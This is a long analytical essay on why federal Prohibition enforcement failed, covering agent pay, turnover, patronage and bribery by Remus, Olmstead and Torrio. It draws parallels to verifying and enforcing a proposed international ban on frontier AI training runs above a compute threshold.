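# Why Prohibition enforcement failed, and what that implies for a ban on frontier AI training

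## What Prohibition banned and what a training ban would ban

Prohibition banned making, selling, moving and importing alcoholic drink throughout the United States from January 1920 to December 1933. A training ban, which so far exists only as a proposal, would forbid anyone to produce an AI model using more than a stated amount of computation. Both bans forbid one use of something that stays legal for other uses. American factories, pharmacies and churches went on using alcohol after 1920, and data centres would go on using AI chips under a training ban. Prohibition's enforcers therefore had to watch a large legal business for a smaller illegal one inside it, and enforcers of a training ban would have to do the same.

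### The Eighteenth Amendment and the Volstead Act

Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and the thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states ratified it on 16 January 1919, according to *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022), part of the official commentary *Constitution Annotated*. One year after ratification, the amendment outlawed the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor for drinking. It gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban, but contained no penalties and created no agency.

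The *National Prohibition Act* of October 1919, commonly called the Volstead Act, applied to drinks containing at least half of one per cent alcohol by volume. It added bartering, delivering, furnishing and possessing to the acts forbidden by the Eighteenth Amendment. It also forbade anyone to sell equipment, or even a recipe, intended for making unlawful liquor. A first conviction for making or selling liquor carried a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in prison; a later one carried a fine of up to $2,000 and between one month and five years in prison. Officers had to seize any vehicle they caught carrying liquor, and a judge could close offending premises for a year.

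Buying and drinking do not appear on the list. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts tried to charge a buyer anyway, in the first such case in the Act's ten years, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw it out in *United States v. Farrar* (1930). Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress had "deliberately and designedly omitted" to make the buyer a criminal, and suggested as a practical reason that a buyer who has committed no crime can testify freely against the seller. Farrar's lawyers pointed out that the Senate had voted 62 to 4 against adding the word "purchase" to the amendment. Customers therefore risked no federal penalty for buying a drink, and federal penalties could deter only the people who supplied it.

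Congress was also lenient toward the home. A household could keep liquor for the family and its guests, though in court the owner had to prove that it was acquired lawfully. Officers could get a warrant to search a private dwelling only if someone was selling liquor there or using part of it for business. They therefore could not get a warrant to search the home of a man who distilled whisky in his kitchen for his own table, even though he was breaking the law.

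Prohibition also permitted some uses of alcohol. A doctor with a permit could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days, on numbered, government-printed forms. Clergy could obtain wine for worship. Registered plants could make industrial alcohol, much of it to be denatured, which means mixed with substances that make it unfit to drink. Breweries could still brew beer of ordinary strength, provided they reduced the alcohol to below half of one per cent before the beer left the factory. An inspector might therefore find vats full of real beer in a brewery that was committing no offence.

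More than half of the thirty-nine sections in the Act's main title authorised or regulated this lawful trade, as the Supreme Court noted. They were meant to reduce the risk of diversion, the movement of goods from a permitted owner or use to a forbidden one.

The Act told the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, the Treasury's chief tax collector, to investigate violations, and told federal prosecutors under the Attorney General to bring the cases. The Treasury set up a Prohibition Unit, and the Coast Guard, the Customs service and some local police helped it enforce the law, according to the Mob Museum's *Prohibition Agents Lacked Training, Numbers to Battle Bootleggers*. Congress exempted the field agents from the civil service rules that covered most of the clerks, which let politicians give the jobs to friends. In 1927 the Treasury reorganised the Unit as a separate Bureau of Prohibition,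 according to *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Treasury 1927-1930* by ATF, the present-day federal alcohol and firearms agency. The Bureau moved to the Justice Department in 1930. "The Prohibition force" here means the agency under either name.

Congress relaxed the Volstead Act in April 1933. The historian David Kyvig writes in *National Prohibition Act (1919)* that for many Americans this already ended Prohibition. The states completed its repeal on 5 December, when they finished ratifying the Twenty-First Amendment.

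### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well on its data, and a frontier run is one of the largest training runs of its time. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the companies that make the largest models, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns from a mass of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

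Analysts usually measure a training run's size by its total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. Reaching such totals takes AI chips, which carry out enormous numbers of operations in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A newer chip that does the work of three H100s counts as three. Researchers call this capacity "compute", and the research group Epoch AI describes it as "a critical ingredient" of AI development (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

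Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It lists this as the largest known run, though developers no longer routinely publish such figures. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months to train Grok 4. On Epoch AI's figures, frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (2025) that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete, in a month, more than twenty runs the size of the one that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

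Some people want governments to ban the largest training runs because they believe advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) attributes this belief to a growing number of experts. Supporters of a ban target training because the size of a run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model, and because the chips it requires are physical goods from a narrow supply chain, which governments can track.

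A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which the law forbids a training run or requires approval for it. It corresponds to the Volstead Act's limit of half of one per cent alcohol. A chemist could test a seized bottle, but inspectors could not reliably tell from a finished model how many FLOP went into it, so they would have to watch the training or reconstruct it from records. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre logs what its chips did, outsiders check the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A monitored facility is a data centre whose chips are registered and whose use is checked by inspectors or instruments. It resembles the brewery with the vats of real beer, because its owner may lawfully hold the chips, run finished models on them and train small models, but would commit an offence by using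 the same machines for too long on one job.

Choosing a compute threshold for a ban is hard, and it became harder in December 2026. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models create safety duties for their developers, though neither law bans models of that size. That December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with Kaplan's explanation that better training methods have lately improved capability more than bigger runs have. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any run above 10^26 FLOP.

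*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and that "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest Claude models used more. Nesov's reply is fair, but a ban set at 10^26 in early 2026 would still have allowed models that were not small by the standards of the time.

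A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but a much smaller hidden cluster would be enough to break the law. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in laws on large developers, according to 机器之心. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 5,000 H100s would take about nineteen months to reach 10^26 FLOP and about two months to reach 10^25.

### When punishment deters and when an inspector stays honest

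Whether either kind of ban works depends partly on the incentives of the people tempted to break it and the officials sent to enforce it.

A would-be violator obeys the law when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *C* is what the punishment costs and *G* is the gain from the violation. Suppose a restaurant owner in 1925 can make an extra $3,000 a year by serving whisky, and the only penalty is the Volstead Act's top fine for a first offence, $1,000. If one such owner in ten is caught and fined, the expected cost is $100, so the owner sells. The owner would sell even if conviction were certain, because the fine is smaller than the profit. If the judge also closes the restaurant for a year, which destroys $5,000 of lawful business, the cost rises to $6,000, and the threat deters the owner only if the chance of punishment is above one in two.

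Multiplying the penalty by the chance of punishment doesn't fully explain why people obey a law. They respond to the chance as they see it, which may be far from the true one, and some fear a small risk of prison more than the calculation would suggest. Others obey a law because it is the law. Still, debates about tougher sentences tend to overlook that the expected penalty is small when the chance of punishment is tiny, even if the sentence is heavy.

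The inspector's calculation has the same form. An inspector refuses a bribe *B* when *q* × *L* > *B*, where *q* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if caught, which includes the job, its future pay and prison. An agent who earns $2,000 a year, could earn $1,500 elsewhere and expects to stay ten years would lose $5,000 by being dismissed, ignoring interest. If the agent would pay another $5,000 to avoid prison, *L* is $10,000. With a one-in-twenty chance of exposure, the expected loss is $500, so a $600 bribe is enough. Doubling the chance of exposure raises the expected loss to $1,000. Doubling the salary instead raises it to $1,500, because the agent then has $25,000 of future pay to lose. Plenty of real agents would refuse any bribe, so the calculation applies only to the others, but a bootlegger needed to find just one of them.

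Inspection gives the invented agent and restaurant owner a reason to agree on a bribe. Once the agent has found the whisky, the owner's chance of losing $6,000 rises from one in two to nearly certain, so the owner would pay almost that much to escape the loss. The agent will take anything above $500, which leaves a wide range of bribes that both would accept. Stiffer penalties for selling widen that range, because they raise what the owner will pay without changing what the agent stands to lose. Each bribe also lowers *p*, since a violation that the inspector has found goes unpunished.

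Three questions follow for every case, whether the ban covers alcohol or computation. Could the authorities detect violations? If not, *p* is close to zero, however severe the legal penalty. Could they keep their inspectors honest, so that the violations they found were punished? And could they hold down demand for the banned thing, or keep enforcing the ban until demand faded? Demand sets *G*, and as long as people will pay enough, somebody will find the risk of supplying it worth taking.

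## The federal Prohibition force, 1920 to 1930

Most of the figures on the honesty of the Prohibition force come from one official inquiry, the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, which President Herbert Hoover appointed in 1929. Historians call it the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman, the former attorney general George Wickersham. It published its findings in the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). The commission could not compel anyone to testify, but everyone it asked gave a statement.

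### Pay and numbers

In July 1920, 839 of the 943 Prohibition agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and only three earned more than $3,000, according to *The Bureau of Prohibition Act, 1927*, the staffing section of the Wickersham Commission's report. Ten years later, a new agent started at $2,300 and could rise to $2,800. American consumer prices have risen about sixteenfold since 1920 and, because they fell between 1920 and 1930, about twentyfold since 1930. In today's money, most agents earned roughly $19,000 to $32,000 in 1920, and the 1930 scale ran from roughly $46,000 to $56,000.

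Whether that pay was low depends on the comparison. A Customs border patrolman, who faced many of the same smugglers, earned $2,100. An enlisted man in the Coast Guard earned $36 a month plus uniform, food and lodging. National income estimates put the average full-time American wage at about $1,400 in 1929, so an agent at the end of the decade earned well above the average. It is fair to call many of the agents of 1920 poorly paid, but by 1930 that description is fair only in comparison with what a bootlegger could offer.

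Roy Haynes, then head of the force, described those offers in the U.S. Senate's *Investigation of Bureau of Internal Revenue* hearings (1925). He had seen agents come into the office with pockets torn by permit holders trying to stuff rolls of banknotes into them. New agents were starting at $1,680 in December 1924. Haynes asked for better salaries, but admitted that the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee doubted that a man's pay had anything to do with his honesty.

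The force was also small. Its enforcement group, which excludes clerks and administrators, grew from 1,512 people in June 1920 to 2,836 in June 1930. The United States had almost 19,000 miles of coast and border. If the whole 1930 group had been posted along it, each officer would have had between six and seven miles to watch, day and night, with nobody left for the interior. In 1925 the government had 280 men patrolling the two land borders, and 110 of them belonged to the Prohibition force.

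The force spent much of its time on lawful alcohol. Haynes told the U.S. Senate that about 1,700 field men had to check 130,000 permits, or some 76 each, besides catching bootleggers. Keeping inspectors inside every licensed brewery would have taken 1,428 men, leaving fewer than 300 for the rest of the country.

Dishonest businesses could therefore go a long time without an inspection. Agents of the Fleischmann Company, which made yeast and alcohol, began releasing alcohol on forged permits in May 1921, and the Prohibition Unit did not find out until November at the earliest. A lawyer for the U.S. Senate inquiry put the quantity at more than 400,000 gallons. Officials told a later session of the inquiry that they had too few officers to inspect often, and that nobody had imagined so large a company would take the risk. The government settled its civil claims for $75,000.

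The Wickersham Commission recommended 60% more agents. Some people in the field wanted far more. One administrator thought a single large city needed 200 agents, and a state police chief wanted 1,000 for his state. Officials in Washington asked for only 500 more nationwide, because they did not think they could train more in the time they had.

### Turnover and dismissals

The Commission measured turnover by counting only the posts that one person left and another filled. Turnover among enforcement officers reached 96% in the year to June 1921 and averaged nearly 40% a year from 1920 to 1930. Of the 2,278 people serving in April 1930 whose joining dates the Commission listed, more than half had joined since the start of 1928, and only 110 had joined in 1920 or earlier.

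The next table shows turnover and dismissals for cause, a category that covered bribery, theft, perjury and other serious misconduct. Each fiscal year ended in June, so 1920 includes only the first months of Prohibition.

| Fiscal year | All employees at year's end | Dismissed for cause | Dismissals as % of employees | Turnover of enforcement officers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,239 | 30 | 1.3 | 15.9 |
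| 1921 | 2,285 | 194 | 8.5 | 96.3 |
| 1922 | 3,573 | 158 | 4.4 | 50.3 |
| 1923 | 3,288 | 197 | 6.0 | 47.5 |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 159 | 4.9 | 27.6 |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 182 | 5.1 | 24.2 |
| 1926 | 3,390 | 108 | 3.2 | 49.5 |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 196 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
| 1928 | 3,846 | 197 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 98 | 2.3 | 31.3 |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 85 | 1.9 | 22.8 |

Over the whole period the force dismissed about 4.2% of its employees a year, counting everyone on the payroll, including clerks. One sentence in the Wickersham Commission's report reads as if the commission had counted only enforcement officers, but its totals show that it counted all staff. Subtracting 11,982 ordinary departures and 1,604 dismissals from 17,972 appointments leaves 4,386 people, exactly the total staff in June 1930. If everyone dismissed had been an enforcement officer, which is unlikely, the rate among officers would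 have been 6.6% a year.

Some accounts instead divide the 1,604 dismissals by the 17,972 appointments and get 9%, which is the share of appointees whom the force eventually dismissed. This is about twice the yearly rate because the average appointment lasted about two years.

Such short careers made bribes cheaper. The hypothetical agent in the previous section, who expected to stay ten years, would have refused any bribe below $500. If the same agent had expected to stay only two years, he would have had $1,000 of extra pay to lose instead of $5,000, and would have accepted any bribe above $300.

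Bribery was certainly more common than the dismissals suggest. Both parties to a bribe want to hide it, and the Commission counted only misconduct that was proved or admitted. It wrote that "it is impossible to say" what share of all misconduct this was. If an agent took bribes and resigned before anyone could prove it, he would normally appear among the 11,982 ordinary departures.

Many of the dismissals, however, had nothing to do with bribes. General Lincoln Andrews, who took charge of enforcement in 1925, gave senators a breakdown of the 875 people who had left because of misconduct by February 1926, including some who had resigned (U.S. Senate, *The National Prohibition Law*, 1926). Of these, 123 left for extortion, bribery or soliciting money, 70 for collusion or conspiracy, and 80 for falsifying their expenses. The force therefore lost about one employee in a hundred each year to known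 cases of bribery and collusion. Few of the guilty were prosecuted. Between January 1920 and March 1926, the courts convicted 148 members of the force of any crime, including drunkenness.

The counts also disagree. Andrews's 875 includes resignations, so it should be higher than the Commission's total for the same years, but the Commission had already counted 920 dismissals by June 1925. Wickersham complained in *Statement by George W. Wickersham* that "unsystematic and unscientific" record-keeping often made reliable statements of fact impossible. Small differences from year to year should not carry much weight.

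### Patronage and two attempts at reform

The agents' jobs were exempt from civil service rules, and politicians used them as rewards. The force lost nearly all its enforcement officers in the fiscal year when the presidency passed from the Democrats to the Republicans. A total of 184 men held the 48 posts of state director between 1921 and 1925, according to the Wickersham Commission's *History of Prohibition Enforcement Before the Bureau of Prohibition Act 1927*. The head of the Prohibition Party complained that politicians had given jobs to saloonkeepers and former bartenders.

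Patronage filled the force with unsuitable people and also let politicians interfere with its work. The Wickersham Commission found that when officials tried to revoke an abused permit, the holder often went to a local politician, who got the investigation slowed or stopped. An agent who owed his job to that politician had a reason to ignore violations even without a bribe.

Andrews, a retired army officer, became Assistant Secretary of the Treasury in April 1925, in charge of the Prohibition force, Customs and the Coast Guard. Five men had held the office in the previous five years, and it had been vacant for eight months. Andrews announced that every agent's appointment would end by 15 October unless he renewed it on merit, and he replaced the 48 state directors with administrators of 24 larger districts. Time (1925) reported one estimate that about 5,000 people applied for jobs.

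Senators objected to losing their patronage. James Watson of Indiana got his state moved into a different district, and in August the Treasury agreed that senators could consult Andrews before he made appointments, according to Time. Andrews had wanted to pay his administrators up to $10,000, but the government's chief auditor ruled that the law allowed no more than $7,500.

The new districts also ended an overlap that may have been useful. Under the old system, mobile agents from regional offices worked in the same places as the state directors' men. The senators' lawyer complained in 1924 that the local agents felt spied on and that their morale suffered. But a second team looking at the same brewery gives the first team a reason to fear exposure. Haynes considered the mobile agents the most helpful part of his force.

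The force remained unstable under Andrews. Turnover among enforcement officers rose to almost 50% in the year of his reorganisation. Within two years, 18 of the 24 districts had at least two administrators, including three districts that had five. In April 1926 a lawyer asked Andrews about the reports on men who had left for misconduct, and he replied that he had never read one. He said he had been too busy reorganising three services. He resigned in March 1927.

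That month Congress placed the whole force under the civil service rules. Agents who had got their jobs without an examination would lose them within six months unless they qualified. Fifty-nine percent of those who sat the examination failed, and the Bureau took until the end of 1929 to replace the people the law made ineligible. The result suggests that most of the men then enforcing the Volstead Act would not have got the job in an open competition, though it does not show how many of them were corrupt.

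### Late training and unfriendly colleagues

For more than seven years the government gave its agents no special training. In the autumn of 1927 it began two-week courses, and in February 1930 it added a correspondence course on criminal investigation, constitutional law and the duties of the job. By then the force's reputation had suffered considerably. Agents had made arrests without enough evidence and searched places unlawfully, so courts threw out their cases. Some agents made such a poor impression as witnesses that juries paid them little attention. According to the Wickersham Commission, many federal prosecutors and judges came to distrust the whole force. Even a bootlegger caught by an honest agent could therefore expect to escape punishment.

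Customs and the Coast Guard distrusted the Prohibition force too. These two older services had long worked together, and the Coast Guard alone had 12,100 officers and men by June 1929, several times as many as the Prohibition force. All three answered to the same Assistant Secretary, but the Commission found that the older two cooperated effectively with the Prohibition force in only a few places, because they did not respect it. The head of the Bureau of Prohibition called cooperation "a little spotty" in 1929 and blamed rivalry in the lower ranks.

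Manufacturers wanted to keep the services apart. In the U.S. Senate's *Bureau of Customs and a Bureau of Prohibition* (1927), a spokesman for their national association objected to a clause that would have let the Treasury give Prohibition duties to Customs officers. He said Customs was already short of staff and his members wanted it to concentrate on imports. Andrews offered to drop the clause.

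Even when the services did work together, the gain could be only local. Coordination at Detroit reduced smuggling across the river there, but the Commission saw evidence that the smugglers had moved to other points along the same border.

### Poor management, or bribes that no salary could match

A supporter of Prohibition told the U.S. Congress in April 1926 that enforcement "has never had a fair trial", and blamed political patronage, among other things. Later figures give this view some support. Between 1928 and 1930, dismissals fell from 197 to 85 even though the staff grew, and turnover among enforcement officers fell from 34% to 23%. Prosecutors and judges also came to trust the agents more. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement concluded that the force had improved continually since the 1927 law but was still inadequate.

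The fall in dismissals could mean that agents became more honest or that their superiors became less watchful. Fifty employees would lose their jobs if superiors caught one in four of 200 who took bribes, or one in twenty of 1,000. Dismissals were also high in 1927 and 1928, when the Bureau was clearing out its old staff, and might have fallen afterwards in any case. They had fallen once before, to 108 in 1926, and rose to 196 the next year.

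The Commission's figures also cover only six months of the rebuilt force's work, which is very little time in which to judge the reforms. The Bureau finished replacing its ineligible staff at the end of 1929, and the figures stop in June 1930.

The opposing view is that good management would have helped little because the bribes were too large. The Wickersham Commission itself described the money available for corruption as "wholly out of proportion to what is practicable in the way of salaries". Organised smugglers could profit if one boatload in five got through. Haynes told senators that a forged form for withdrawing alcohol might be worth $1,000 or even $50,000. An agent on $1,680 a year would have needed about thirty years to earn the larger sum.

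The salary needed to make an agent refuse a bribe depends heavily on the chance of exposure. Suppose an agent could earn $1,500 a year elsewhere, would pay $5,000 to stay out of prison, and is offered a $5,000 bribe. If the chance of exposure is one in twenty, the agent must have $100,000 to lose before refusing makes sense. Someone who expects to stay ten years would need a salary of $11,000 a year. If the chance is one in four, $20,000 is enough, and the required salary falls to $3,000, only slightly above what an experienced agent earned in 1930. At the same one-in-four chance, someone who expects to stay two years would need $9,000.

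The two views are less opposed than they seem, because high turnover and weak supervision, both management failures, were part of the reason no ordinary salary could compete with the bribes. What was "practicable" also depended on what Congress would pay. Paying all 2,836 enforcement officers $11,000 a year would have cost about $31 million, roughly twice the force's entire budget for 1930 but only about 1% of federal spending.

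Bad recruitment alone may not explain the corruption. The Commission reported that corruption had spread to services that had been "above suspicion" before Prohibition. Liquor money reached those services even though they had not started with an untrained staff of political appointees. However, the Commission saw no comparable trouble in enforcing the narcotics laws, although breaking them was also enormously profitable and narcotics were easier to hide. It attributed the difference to public support for those laws. It gave no figures on corruption among narcotics agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

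The personnel record shows that the force was far too small for its task, that it lost experienced people almost as fast as it found them, and that at least several hundred of its members abused their positions. It does not show what share of agents took bribes in any year. It also cannot be used to separate the effect of higher pay from that of examinations, training and longer service, because all of these changed within a few years and in every district. Nobody tried paying agents several times the ordinary wage, so whether that would have kept them honest is unknown.

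The commissioners disagreed even after seeing all this material. Some wanted to give the improved force a further trial. Others thought ten years had already proved national Prohibition unenforceable, and wanted to revise the Eighteenth Amendment at once.

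## How bribery worked in Cincinnati, Seattle and Chicago

Large liquor businesses bribed many people outside the Prohibition force, from patrolmen to friends of the Attorney General. Who they bribed depended on how they got their liquor. George Remus, in Cincinnati, took whiskey out of government-supervised warehouses and needed permits. Roy Olmstead smuggled it into Seattle from Canada and needed the police to leave his deliveries alone. In Chicago, Johnny Torrio and then Al Capone sold beer from full-sized breweries, which were hard to hide from neighbours, so they tried to bribe the police and politicians of whole districts.

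### George Remus and medicinal whiskey

Remus had been a pharmacist and then a criminal lawyer in Chicago. When Prohibition began, he defended bootleggers and decided that a man who understood the law could do better than they had. Bonded warehouses still held a large stock of whiskey from before Prohibition, which its owners could withdraw only with a government permit. According to Batchelor's biography of Remus, *The Rise and Fall of the Bootleg King* (2025), about 80% of the country's bourbon was within 300 miles of Cincinnati, so Remus moved there.

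Remus began by buying distilleries, which gave him the whiskey in their warehouses. In May 1924 he told a U.S. Senate committee that he had paid between $25,000 and $300,000 for them, according to The Concord Daily Tribune's *Facts About Money Paid to Jess W. Smith* (1924). The Fleischmann distillery in Cincinnati cost him $185,000. He then set up drug companies, which could lawfully buy whiskey to supply pharmacies. The companies got permits, withdrew the whiskey and sold it to bootleggers. The Cincinnati & Hamilton County Public Library's *Throwback Thursday* describes this as buying liquor legally and "stealing" it from himself. Until the whiskey disappeared, it was lawful medicine with papers to prove it. Remus told the senators that hardly an ounce of medicinal liquor was prescribed honestly.

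Remus's scheme depended on the permits, which state-level officials issued for a large fee, Batchelor writes in *The Bourbon King, The Inside Story*. Remus said these officials "received considerations". In Washington, Remus paid Jess Smith, the companion of Attorney General Harry Daugherty. Smith was an unofficial aide, but Time reported that several Justice Department employees testified they had taken orders from him. Remus said he first gave Smith $50,000 in thousand-dollar bills, according to the Omaha Morning Bee's *Bootlegger Bares Bribe of $250,000* (1924). He also paid Smith $1.50 to $2.50 a case for permits, and he put the total for protection at $250,000 to $300,000. In return, he escaped prosecution for a year and a half, during which he distributed 600,000 to 800,000 gallons.

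Those figures are roughly consistent. A case held about three gallons, so 600,000 gallons filled about 200,000 cases, and at $1.50 a case the fees come to about $300,000. If the fee per case was part of the total, Smith's protection cost Remus between 30 and 50 cents a gallon, while the federal tax on spirits for drinking was $6.40 a gallon, according to testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Investigation of the Bureau of Internal Revenue (1925).

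Remus was an imperfect witness. He was in prison when he testified, and Smith, who had killed himself a year earlier, could not respond. Remus offered to produce cheques, but he said he had never asked what Smith did with the money, so his testimony doesn't show that Daugherty received any of it.

The protection also failed. Agents from Indiana, outside the territory where Remus had paid most of his bribes, raided his farm near Cincinnati in October 1921. A jury convicted him of conspiracy the next year. Smith kept promising Remus that he would never go to prison, and took another $20,000 or $30,000 from him in the spring of 1923. Remus began a two-year sentence in Atlanta early in 1924. The raid supports Roy Haynes's view that agents from outside the local office were especially useful.

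At his peak, Remus controlled 30% of the illegal liquor Americans drank, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Bootleg King and the Ambitious Prosecutor Who Took Him Down*, or 35% of all liquor in the country, according to CrimeReads' *The Bluestocking Lawyer vs the Bootleg King*. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody measured the trade. His importance in Cincinnati is easier to believe. He employed about 3,500 people there, many of whose neighbours had lost jobs in bars and breweries, and his supporters treated him as a benefactor.

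Thieves could also take whiskey without a permit if an official inside the warehouse helped them. In November 1925 the Evening Star reported that a federal grand jury had indicted the collector of internal revenue in St. Louis, along with several politicians, over a $1.8 million plot to remove Jack Daniel whiskey. Remus had backed the syndicate that bought the whiskey, but he testified to the grand jury and escaped indictment. The accused included the warehouse's gauger, who measured the contents of the barrels. According to the Moline Daily Dispatch, he was a state senator's brother and had held the post while the conspirators were allegedly "milking" the barrels. Posting an inspector permanently in a warehouse makes theft much harder to hide from him, but thieves then know exactly whom to bribe.

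### Industrial alcohol

The old whiskey would eventually run out, but factories kept making new alcohol. According to The Mob Museum, American plants produced about 170 million gallons of industrial alcohol a year for products such as paint, perfume and antifreeze. Most of it was denatured.

*Enforcement*, the part of the Wickersham Commission's report that covers illegal supply, explains how bootleggers obtained the alcohol. Anyone could buy completely denatured alcohol, which contained substances that made it unfit to drink. Many industries could not use it in that form, so the law also let permit holders buy "specially denatured" alcohol, which had milder additives that a chemist could remove fairly easily. A bootlegger therefore needed a company with a plausible use for the alcohol, a permit in its name and somebody to remove the additives. Inspectors could check the first buyer, but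 they had trouble tracing later sales without prying into the affairs of many honest firms.

Independent denaturing plants were an especially large source of diversion. They bought pure alcohol from distilleries and were supposed to add the denaturants themselves. The Commission saw little legitimate need for them and thought few were genuine businesses.

Diversion of industrial alcohol peaked around 1926 and then fell. The government closed most of the independent plants, kept politicians out of permit decisions and, from 1928, capped annual production. By 1930 fewer than thirty companies made industrial alcohol, at about fifty plants. This was probably the most successful regulation of the Prohibition era, and it worked largely by reducing the number of places the government had to watch.

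Even so, the inspectors inside the plants could not really verify what the companies told them. The law required a government gauger to be present during all operations and every outlet to be locked. But a modern plant ran too fast for the required tests, and estimating its output took more chemistry than most gaugers knew. The Commission concluded that the government was relying on the honesty of the large producers. It saw no recent reason to doubt them, but warned that they might be tempted if bootleggers lost their other supplies. The director of Prohibition estimated, based partly on guesses about how much alcohol honest industries needed, that 9 million proof gallons (4.5 million gallons of pure alcohol) were still diverted in the year to June 1930.

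Better regulation was only one reason for the fall. Bootleggers had also learned to make good spirits quickly and cheaply in their own stills, so they needed less industrial alcohol. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913 and about six times as many in 1929, when state officers seized at least as many again. Even so, the Commission thought that each campaign left at least as many stills running as before.

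The owners of the larger stills treated seizures as a business expense. They paid their workers' fines and legal fees, supported the families of those who went to prison, and rehired the workers when they came out. Workers therefore had much less to lose by being caught, and the owners could spread the expense over a great deal of whiskey.

### Roy Olmstead and the Seattle police

Olmstead was a lieutenant in the Seattle police when Prohibition agents caught him landing Canadian whisky in March 1920. He lost his job, paid a $500 fine, and went into smuggling full time. According to Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), Olmstead put $10,000 into the business and eleven partners put in $1,000 each. The business had at least fifty employees and sales of more than $2 million a year.

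Ships brought the liquor to British Columbia, and smaller boats carried it down the coast to Washington state. The partners stored it on a ranch outside Seattle and in smaller hiding places around the city. Customers telephoned their orders to a central office, where a manager passed them to delivery men waiting in another room. On some days the business sold 200 cases.

Olmstead's operation could not have run so openly without help from the police. When officers arrested one of his men, Olmstead telephoned members of the force and got him released. He also promised officers money over the telephone. Taft's opinion does not include the amounts, so they can't be compared with Remus's. Olmstead had an advantage over Remus because he had worked with these policemen and presumably knew whom to ask.

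Federal agents tapped the telephones that made the business efficient, attaching wires to the lines in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the partners' houses. They listened for nearly five months, and their typed notes filled 775 pages. They heard customers placing orders, partners discussing lost shipments and Olmstead dealing with the police. With this evidence, the agents did not need to find every cache of liquor or persuade a Seattle policeman to testify.

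Tapping a telephone was a crime in Washington state. Olmstead and other defendants argued that using the wiretap evidence also violated the U.S. Constitution, which bars the government from conducting unreasonable searches or forcing people to testify against themselves. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Taft reasoned that the agents had not carried out a search, because they had entered nobody's home or office and taken no physical object, and that nobody had forced the defendants to talk on the telephone.

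Justice Louis Brandeis replied in dissent that the Constitution had to protect privacy against new inventions as well as old ones. He thought a government that broke the law to catch criminals would teach people to despise the law. Congress restricted the disclosure of intercepted calls in 1934, and the Court abandoned Taft's reasoning in 1967.

Olmstead went to prison for four years. His case is the best evidence from Prohibition that federal investigators could succeed even where smugglers had bribed the local police. A business of fifty people has to coordinate its work, and the messages can be easier to intercept than the goods. But investigators needed months of wiretapping to break up one company, and other smugglers kept supplying Seattle.

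### Torrio, Capone and the police in Chicago

Torrio took over a Chicago vice business in 1920, after the murder of its owner, James Colosimo. He bought whiskey from outside, including bourbon from Remus, as Batchelor recounts. But beer was central to his trade. It is bulky and cheap for its weight, so it had to come from nearby, and saloons needed fresh barrels every few days. A policeman who walked the same streets each week would know where the barrels went. Torrio acquired interests in several breweries, paid for police protection and persuaded the main gangs to accept separate sales territories.

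This arrangement depended on a friendly city government, and in 1923 Chicago elected Mayor William Dever, who ordered the police to enforce the law. His police chief, Morgan Collins, reportedly refused an offer of $100,000 a month from Torrio. In May 1924 Collins's men arrested Torrio at a brewery and handed him to federal prosecutors because Collins did not trust the local ones. Torrio and Capone had already moved much of their business to Cicero, a suburb outside Dever's control. On election day there in April 1924, their gunmen threatened voters and seized election workers to keep a friendly administration in office.

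The agreement among the gangs also broke down. Dean O'Banion, who ran the North Side, had sold Torrio his share of the brewery shortly before the raid, apparently knowing the police were coming. Gunmen killed O'Banion that November. His allies shot Torrio in January 1925. Torrio survived but left the business to Capone.

Illegal markets tend to favour people who are good at violence because the law doesn't protect the participants. A brewer cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay for a thousand barrels, or call the police when a rival steals the delivery truck, so a brewer who can frighten debtors and guard trucks loses less. Violence can also keep competitors out of a territory, which raises the price of beer there. Bribery strengthens the effect, since a gang that has bribed the police can have them raid its rivals.

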